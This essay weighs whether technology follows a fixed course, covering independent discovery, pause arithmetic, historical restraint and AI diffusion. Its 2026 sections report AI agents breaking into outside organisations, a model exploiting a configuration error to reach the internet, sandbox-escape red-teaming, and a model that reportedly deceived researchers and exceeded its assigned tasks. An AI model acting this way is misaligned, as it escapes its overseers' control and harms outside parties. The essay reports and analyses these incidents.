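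It is also unclear what counts as the same invention. In 1922, Ogburn and Thomas listed five claimants to the steamboat, among them the Marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat moved up the Saône in 1783, and Robert Fulton, who began a commercial service on the Hudson in 1807. Of the two, only Fulton's boat started an industry. In *Idea twins*, Bikard notes that the list set off a long argument about how similar two ideas must be to count as one. He told INSEAD Knowledge that his own database of paired scientific papers lets each user set the threshold.

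### How common it is

Ogburn and Thomas listed 150 discoveries that several people had made independently, but they did not collect discoveries made by only one person, so their list does not show how common independent discovery is. Merton was right if the 150 cases came from 300 discoveries, but a second discoverer is rare if they came from 150,000. The economist Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, therefore looked for studies that had counted both kinds of discovery.

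The rates he found are low. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5% of projects end that way. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared data bank before publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to see when two teams had worked on the same protein, and found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of American patent applications.

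Hagstrom's survey also explains why scientists feel that being beaten to a result is normal, since some 63% of them had experienced it at least once. A scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at some point, even though the chance on any one project is only 2.5%.

Clancy uses these rates to work out what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), so the typical idea would more likely than not still be missing. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may well rise as related knowledge accumulates.

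More importantly, it treats all ideas alike, but people compete for ideas that look valuable. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody has rediscovered it after 20 years falls to 12%.

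Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tested this on important inventions only. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other inventors. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105, or 55%. For 72, or 38%, more than one person had succeeded or come close. The share barely changed over the period and was similar for chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions. Both 55% and 38% are far above 3%, but well below the share given by the legal scholar Lemley, who writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys show almost all significant technologies had two or more nearly simultaneous inventors.

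Even Potter's lower figures may overstate the support for the capability view. His 105 include cases where someone had only described a workable idea. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on something like a transistor in 1926, but he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs made the first working transistor 21 years later. Potter also found it hard to tell who had worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, which makes it tough and elastic, but Hancock apparently began after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how he had made it. Potter excluded that case, which someone compiling a less careful list would count as proof that vulcanised rubber would have arrived without Goodyear.

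### The trunk and the branches

Clancy concludes that the main body of scientific and technical knowledge would probably have developed anyway, but that its smaller branches could have developed differently. The ideas most easily missed are those that turn out to matter but did not look promising beforehand, since few people will have been working on them.

There are good reasons to expect that two histories that diverged long ago would both contain engines, electric light and computers, though they might differ a great deal in when these appeared, in what order and in what design. The differences would arise because inventors mostly combine things that already exist, and there are too many combinations for anyone to try. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and more than 75 million sets of five. People explore a tiny part of this, somewhat haphazardly, and whatever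 gets an early lead then attracts the money, the trained staff and the improvements. The similarities would arise because most combinations are useless, the laws of nature are the same for everyone, and inventors can aim at a need they already know about, which biological evolution cannot do.

Wars have provided rough tests of whether the same discoveries would arrive anyway, by cutting scientific communities off from each other. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Scientists on the two sides diverged instead of making the same discoveries in parallel, and the titles of their papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole fields that Americans hardly worked in. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck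 on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But if both sides had still made the same basic discoveries, one would expect the separation to have done little harm to American mathematics as a whole, and it is far from clear that it did much.

In AI, the trunk would be something like large neural networks trained on a great deal of data. The branches would include Google's transformer design and OpenAI's decision to release a chatbot to the public. Researchers have since built language models on other designs, and some match transformers of similar size on many tasks, which suggests that the trunk did not depend on the transformer. But these researchers already knew what transformers could do, a little like Hancock with his piece of rubber, so their work was not fully independent.

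Two histories could reach the same level of AI capability and still differ in ways that matter for social outcomes. For example, a company might keep a model to itself in one history and let anyone download it in the other, which would change who can use the model and who can withdraw it.

### When GPT-4 became possible

Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and they base their estimate of a two-year wait on this. They don't show the calculation, but a rough one supports them. According to press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about three months. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. At around $10,000 each, the chips would have cost $250 million, under 4% of the $6.7 billion in revenue that Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the year to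 January 2021.

The date on which a model becomes possible depends partly on how much someone is willing to risk on it. Nvidia's previous chip, the V100, ran at about 40% of the A100's speed on this kind of work, so by the same arithmetic the job would have needed about 62,000 of them. At the same price per chip, they would have cost about $620 million, a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2020. In principle, a determined buyer could have started in 2019. But Microsoft's entire investment in OpenAI that year was $1 billion, and hardly anyone else would have risked most of such a sum on a single language model.

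To judge whether a second company was about to build a similar model, one has to look at when others caught up. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), in May 2020. Huawei, the Korean company Naver and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced models of about that size roughly a year later, between April and August 2021. Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which many users judged roughly equal to GPT-4, came out in early 2024, about a year after GPT-4.

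But they had already seen it done, so a year is too short an estimate of the delay without OpenAI. Before GPT-3, it was not widely accepted that making a language model much larger would make it useful for so many tasks. It was the kind of idea Clancy considers fragile, one whose importance is clear only afterwards. Still, others could have discovered it. By 2020 Google was training large conversational models and had the money and chips to go further. Without OpenAI, a delay of a few years seems more plausible than a few months or a few decades. Allan Dafoe similarly guesses that reinforcement learning from human feedback would have come two years later without its inventors.

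### How much a pause delays the frontier

The gap between leader and followers has since narrowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model stayed in the lead at about seven weeks in 2026. It found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by about four months.

We can use these figures to estimate what one developer's restraint could achieve. Suppose the leader stops work for *P* months while its nearest rival, *L* months behind, continues at its usual pace. The rival reaches the level at which the leader stopped after *L* months.

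- If the leader resumes before then, nobody has overtaken it, and the frontier is *P* months behind where it would have been.
- If the leader is still waiting, the rival becomes the new frontier. It has always been *L* months behind the leader's old schedule and still is, so the frontier is *L* months late however long the leader goes on waiting.

The delay is therefore the smaller of *P* and *L*. With a rival seven weeks behind, a pause of one month delays the frontier by one month, but a pause of six months or ten years delays it by only seven weeks. If every developer of closed models paused for six months while developers of open models continued, the pause would delay the frontier by about four months. Since Chinese companies make many of the best open models, four months is also a crude guess at the delay if all American developers paused instead.

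The weak point is the assumption that rivals carry on at their usual pace, because part of that pace comes from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff and copy its products. They also train models on its models' answers, a technique known as distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford turned a small model from Meta into a passable assistant for less than $600 by training it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. The leader's results also help rivals raise money, since investors are more willing to fund something that has already worked.

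If rivals progress at only a fraction *r* of their usual pace while the leader is idle, they make *rP* months of progress during the pause instead of *P*. The delay is then *L* + (1 − *r*)*P*, or *P* if that is smaller. The table applies this formula to a 26-week pause, counting four months as 17 weeks.

| Who stops | Delay if the others keep their pace | Delay if the others slow to half |
|---|---|---|
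| Only the leader (*L* = 7 weeks) | 7 weeks | 20 weeks |
| All developers of closed models (*L* = 17 weeks) | 17 weeks | 26 weeks |

If followers depend this heavily on the leader, the joint pause delays the frontier by its full length. Nobody has measured *r*, and it could be above one, because the leader's customers, investors and frustrated engineers might move to the rival and speed it up. In that case, even seven weeks would be too high an estimate.

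*L* is also hard to measure. Epoch's figures cover only publicly known models, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A developer that holds its models back longer than its rivals do is further ahead than it appears. The estimate is also a median, so half of all leads last longer. The lead in a particular capability, such as finding flaws in software, may be much larger than an average over many tests suggests.

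The answer depends heavily on the date. Removing OpenAI in 2018 might have delayed AI by years, while removing any one frontier developer in 2026 might delay it by weeks or months. This favours the capability view about the present. It is little evidence of what all the leading developers could do together, because *L* is then the distance to whoever remains outside the agreement, and if nobody remains outside, the delay is *P*.

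### Trends that people plan around

Another argument for a fixed course is that technological trends are smooth. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly argues that some measures of progress stay on trend even when people try to shift them, and cites Moore's law as an example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. The trend then roughly held for about 40 years, through recessions and the rise and fall of most of the companies involved.

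But chipmakers knew about Moore's law and planned by it. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry, later joined by others, published roadmaps that listed what each coming generation of chips would require and when. Moore came to call it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law.

The situation resembles an assurance game. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, new chemicals and new design software, all from different firms. A lithography company that spends billions on a new machine will have no buyers if it finishes two years early and will have lost its customers if it finishes two years late. Each firm does best to be ready when it expects the others to be, and the roadmap gave them all the same date. A different shared expectation, such as a doubling every three years,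 might have held just as steadily. The trend could therefore have depended on the firms' shared expectations even if no single firm's actions had much effect on it.

However, a shared target can settle how fast an industry moves only within the limits of physics. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but the chips became too hot and speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz.

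The growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, involves choice more directly. Epoch estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year for the largest models. Chips were improving much more slowly. If compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 40% more of it each year, spending must nearly triple annually. Four years of such growth multiply compute by 256. With flat budgets, better chips alone would have taken more than 16 years to do the same. Researchers also find ways to get more from a given amount of compute, which would have shortened the wait for comparable models, but training compute grew this fast largely because boards and investors agreed to spend more.

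A determinist can reply that investors agreed to fund larger models because each one performed better and the returns looked good. That answer is fair only as long as the returns keep looking good, so the trend depends on investors' beliefs, which can change faster than the technology does.

Earlier choices also affected which kind of AI could benefit from this money. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the late 1980s, but neural networks need a vast number of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another. Graphics chips can do many multiplications at once because video games need this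 too. In 2012 Google used about 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores, to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

Graphics chips were developed for video games, not for AI, and people who wanted better-looking games paid for them for more than a decade. If those people had preferred another hobby, the compute that Barnett and colleagues date to 2020 would presumably have arrived later, and some approach better suited to ordinary processors might have attracted the money and talent in the meantime.

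The lottery may continue, because companies now design chips around the models that already dominate. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an alternative way of recognising images, which run poorly on chips built for standard networks. A researcher with such an idea has to beat the existing models on hardware made for them, or persuade someone to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new chip before anyone has shown that the idea works. This weakens the inference that rival developers build similar models within weeks of each other because only one efficient solution exists, as Barnett and colleagues believe. The models may instead be similar because the developers all buy similar chips, hire from the same universities and start from the same papers.

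## Can developers and states hold back a capability that pays?

A developer whose rivals are only weeks behind gives up a lot by stopping and delays frontier progress very little. On the competition view, restraint will therefore be brief, cover only part of the work, or concern technologies with good substitutes. On the choice view, companies with similar capabilities and rivals will behave differently because different people run them, and competitors will keep an agreement to hold back if each can check that the others are keeping it.

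Much of the evidence fits both views. A company might pause for only two weeks because a repair takes that long or because a rival would overtake it in a third week, and the two pauses would look the same. The most useful cases are those in which restraint was expensive and somebody had a good reason to abandon it.

### Five older attempts

On either view, whether restraint lasts should depend partly on how large the advantage is and how quickly it comes, what could replace the technology, how many actors could develop it, and whether outsiders could tell if they did.

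| Technology | Advantage | Closest substitute | Who could develop it | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, as soon as they work | An ally's nuclear weapons | A few dozen industrial states | Usually, because the plants are large |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, after years of building | Coal, gas and hydropower | A few dozen industrial states | Easily |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them | Many states | Rarely, because vaccine makers use similar equipment |
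| Human cloning | Small, after decades | Other fertility treatments | Many laboratories | Only by testing the child |
| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Nothing as good | Any good programmer | Rarely, because software is easy to copy |

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control technology, and they conclude that humanity failed. It did fail to prevent the weapons from being built, but they have spread less than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Sweden and South Korea started programmes and stopped. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

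American protection gave many countries a substitute for their own bomb, and South Africa's government had less to fear once Cuban troops began to leave Angola. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory, which predicts weaker pressure where rivalry is weaker. Inspections helped too, though Iraq hid a programme from inspectors until after its defeat in 1991. Barnett and colleagues are right that somebody was likely to build the bomb, but their argument doesn't explain why there are nine nuclear powers rather than 25, which would be a different social outcome.

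Having substitutes makes it easier for a country to refuse a technology, but the country still has to decide whether to. The United States had other fuels, which helps explain why it almost stopped building new nuclear reactors, though it still runs more reactors than any other country and gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from them. Substitutes don't explain why similar countries chose differently. France and Italy both depended heavily on imported fuel when oil prices rose in 1973. France built dozens of reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy closed its last reactor in 1990. It now imports more than a tenth of its electricity, some of it from French reactors.

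In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers doubted that armies could rely on weapons that depended on the wind and took days to work, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972 it joined Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused at least 66 deaths, which the government blamed on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

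Both superpowers had the same substitute and made opposite decisions, which fits the view that choices drive outcomes. The failure of a treaty that nobody could verify also fits this view. But we can learn little from this case about capabilities that give an advantage, because the Soviet Union got no visible advantage from its work.

Checking matters more as the gain from cheating grows. Suppose two states agree to give up a weapon. A state that cheats gains *g* a year until the other finds out. Both then resume the race, and each is worse off by 2 a year than if they had kept the agreement. Let *v* be the chance of discovery each year, and suppose each state values a year at a fraction *d* of the one before. Cheating doesn't pay if

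> *v* ≥ *g*(1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

With *d* = 0.9 and *g* = 1, a 6% chance of discovery each year is enough to deter both states from cheating. With *g* = 10, the chance must be 56%. With *g* = 20, even certain discovery would not deter them, because one year's gain outweighs all the later losses. An agreement to hold back a very valuable capability therefore needs either excellent inspections or a penalty worse than a return to the race.

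Encryption was close to the worst case for control. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, limited its export, and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode messages. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but it did not charge the best known of them, Phil Zimmermann. It investigated him for about three years after his program PGP spread abroad, then closed the case in 1996. They also say the controls collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper chip, but most of the export limits lasted until 2000, and until then American companies often sold foreigners deliberately weakened software. The controls delayed strong encryption for many ordinary users but could not keep it from people who wanted it badly.

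Barnett and colleagues compare this case with Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated by taking the designs abroad. Both governments were trying to confine information. A finished AI model is also information, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy it as easily as PGP. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, since it takes large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make. If AI follows these precedents, governments will find it easier to restrain training than to take back a model that has already spread.

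### Cloning, and whether anything could refute the rule

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Barnett and colleagues infer little from one generation of restraint because the benefits of cloning would take so long to appear.

The explanation is reasonable, but there are competing ones. Cloning is dangerous for the child. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Few parents want a clone, many countries forbid it, and a doctor who produced one would probably lose his career.

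Horses make a better comparison, because a cloned horse can compete within a few years. In Argentina, leading polo players ride clones of champion mares. Thoroughbred racing has no clones, because its breeding authorities register only foals conceived by natural mating and can check a foal's parents with a DNA test. A clone of a great racehorse might well win races, but no one can enter it. People have held back a fast-acting technology for years in a sport where a few authorities control entry and cheating is hard to hide.

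Barnett and colleagues could correctly reply that a racehorse is not an overwhelming economic advantage, but the example shows a problem with their rule. Cloning is unprofitable in racing because of the rules. If we judge whether a technology brings a decisive advantage by its effects under existing rules, every technology that was successfully restrained will seem not to have mattered.

Drago objects that their position is unfalsifiable for a similar reason. They judge a technology's usefulness by whether people developed it, so any technology left undeveloped counts as not decisive. He also notes that they first claimed that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, then narrowed this to technologies with overwhelming advantages. They were entitled to narrow the claim, but the narrower version still lets them count any restraint, however long, as delay.

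A prediction with a deadline would avoid this problem. Barnett and colleagues come close to making one when they say that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. If a large economy banned AI that fully replaces workers and was still keeping pace with its rivals ten years later, Barnett and colleagues would be wrong about the case they care about most.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

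Events in 2026 tested both the competition view and the choice view, and an early case showed that a developer's promise to hold back may not last. Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. The company rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

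This is the clearest case of competition shaping a rule, because the company explicitly made its policy depend on its rival's position. The rule is sensible, since a company with no lead can hardly delay the frontier by pausing alone. Anthropic kept its original promise in place while it required little sacrifice, then withdrew it as its models approached the point where the company might have to act on it.

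But competition did not force every company to adopt the same rule. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI kept that requirement, although the framework lets it adjust its standards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

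### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI had to apply its rule in August. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was already dealing with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out in July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lists what it stopped:

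- Immediately after the break-in, it paused its frontier models' work in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet.
- It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.
- It kept many other Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

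The pause was partial, which fits the competition view. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. It judged its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on the most advanced cybersecurity features. Customers began getting Astra that week.

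OpenAI slowed work on Astra under a rule it had published more than a year earlier, so the slowdown was more than a reaction to bad publicity. The two-week pause went further than the rule required, and OpenAI attributed it to the break-in. The break-in therefore explains the timing better than rivalry or a change in the leadership's views.

Anthropic at first said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Two rivals with different written policies had similar accidents and stopped the riskiest part of their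 work, which makes the character of either company's leaders a less likely explanation for the pauses.

The new safeguards may prove a harder test than the pauses because OpenAI has to keep devoting computing to them. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. A company that monitors everything can therefore do 100 units of work with the computing that a rival without monitoring would use to do 120. On the competition view, companies will gradually cut such monitoring unless it protects them from something worse than the lost computing.

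Governments can reduce the competitive disadvantage of restraint by requiring it of every company. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Such a law would burden a company that already does this less than one that doesn't, so OpenAI may have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons for the request. Whatever the motive, the law would change the incentives of every developer California can regulate.

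The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The incident again explains when OpenAI stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and resumed both on 1 October. Before resuming, it fixed the weaknesses that teams of its own agents had found by trying to break out of their restricted environments.

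OpenAI has resumed training but will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) adds that Anthropic had made a similar change two weeks earlier.

Anthropic's decision doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the competition view, in which one company's restraint is another's opportunity. Anthropic restricted its own models instead of exploiting OpenAI's trouble. But the restriction was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. OpenAI had built a large store of saved web pages where models could practise browsing without touching a real server. Companies gave up the live internet for training once they could do without it, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

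There is little sign that anyone overtook OpenAI during the pauses. They lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven weeks that the median leading model stayed ahead in 2026. A rival seven weeks behind that worked at its usual pace for 11 days would have closed less than a quarter of the gap. The pauses were therefore short enough for a leading company to take without losing its lead, as the competition view predicts. But they may also have lasted as long as the repairs took. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to see what OpenAI did if a rival caught up before the repairs were finished, and that did not happen.

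### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI held back a capability that customers would presumably have paid for.

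OpenAI soon released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, at a fifth of the price. Sol therefore brought an existing level of capability to more people. Its release does not show that customers got GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities under another name.

Customers didn't have to wait long for an improved Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so if GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, they waited 17 to 47 days longer.

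The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was at least as dangerous as its predecessor on OpenAI's own scale. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and that it was the company's first public model to reach "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. OpenAI had held back the previous model without visibly losing its place at the frontier.

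OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a free decision than any other 2026 case. The model had not yet harmed any outsider, no law required OpenAI to cancel it, and competition gave the company a reason to release it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, especially for the business customers OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time of the November launch, and a serious accident could have cost it more than losing a month or two of sales. Either caution or commercial interest alone might therefore have led OpenAI to cancel the release.

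### What company statements leave open

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, cites the pauses and the withheld model as evidence that the company is pacing its development. They are some evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its original schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much they delayed its models. OpenAI says that the August measures brought "great cost and delays" but gives no figure for either. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but that estimate doesn't cover the lost training time, whose value could be far higher or lower.

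Outsiders also learn of these decisions when a company chooses to tell them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on the 23rd, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If a company quietly decided against a pause or took one, the public record might not show it. Other developers' silence is therefore poor evidence that they never held anything back.

Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival deciding whether to match a pause would have even less evidence, because it would lack the reviewers' access to internal systems.

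### Promises made together

This lack of outside checking is one reason joint restraint is hard. By August the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported its three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. But Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

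The companies promised the part that each could carry out alone and that slowed nobody down much. It could still be useful. Evaluators working inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were really pausing, which developers in an assurance game need to know. They could also make a secret breach of an agreement more likely to be discovered. But there was not yet any agreement on pace for them to check.

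On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The signatories can keep the accord without giving up any capability, so keeping it would be little evidence of whether they could hold back a profitable one. A company breaking it to get ahead would be stronger evidence.

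The United States and China also agreed in September to talk about AI, though they used different names for it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a Chinese announcement of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another meeting in or by November and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

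By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. An incident channel is the easiest part to maintain. Neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack, and a warning reveals little, so each has a reason to use the channel honestly even if it distrusts the other on everything else.

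On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and Trump said at a summit in the same city that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

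The military understanding covers a use of AI that could bring a military advantage. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. Waiting for a person to approve each decision gives up some of that speed. Like the ban on biological weapons, the understanding provides for no inspections. A breach would be at least as hard to detect, because satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show whether an officer approved a strike or had time to refuse it.

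## Does the same capability have the same social effects everywhere?

Developers withhold few AI capabilities, and they often release a new model in dozens of countries on the same day. If capabilities largely determine outcomes, that model should affect jobs, output and politics in much the same way wherever people use it. On the institutional view, the effects should differ from place to place, because laws, employers, unions and expectations differ.

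It is hard to tell early on which view is right. Suppose a hospital gets little benefit from AI. Its managers may be slow to adapt, in which case better-run hospitals will push them to catch up. Or the law on who can treat patients may keep the effect small permanently. Both have happened with older technologies.

### Four stages between a model and a society

Narayanan and Kapoor call their version of the institutional view AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, and they expect AI to have profound effects. They argue that a long causal chain connects a new capability to a social outcome, and that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. People and governments therefore have many opportunities to shape what happens.

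The chain has four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, illustrates them with software:

1. Researchers develop a capability, such as that of large language models.
2. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI.
3. Early users learn what a product is good for, and some begin making simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt, until people routinely have software made just for them.

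Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest because many people have to change together. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove such obstacles by improving its own design, so they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly.

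They also distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people start using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Surveys can hide this difference. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

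These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but use was still very uneven in 2026. According to Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, fewer than 1% of consumers used agents such as OpenAI's Codex, compared with 17% of people inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. Wharton attributes the difference mainly to how well organisations support such tools. But OpenAI also employs unusually many programmers, for whom Codex was built, so the difference partly reflects people's jobs.

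A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *ai is not normal technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because we would expect slow early diffusion whether institutions limit the effects permanently or only postpone them.

### Forty years for the electric motor

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the most famous delay, the slow spread of electric motors through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, and their share passed half only around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David estimated that electric motors accounted for about half of the jump.

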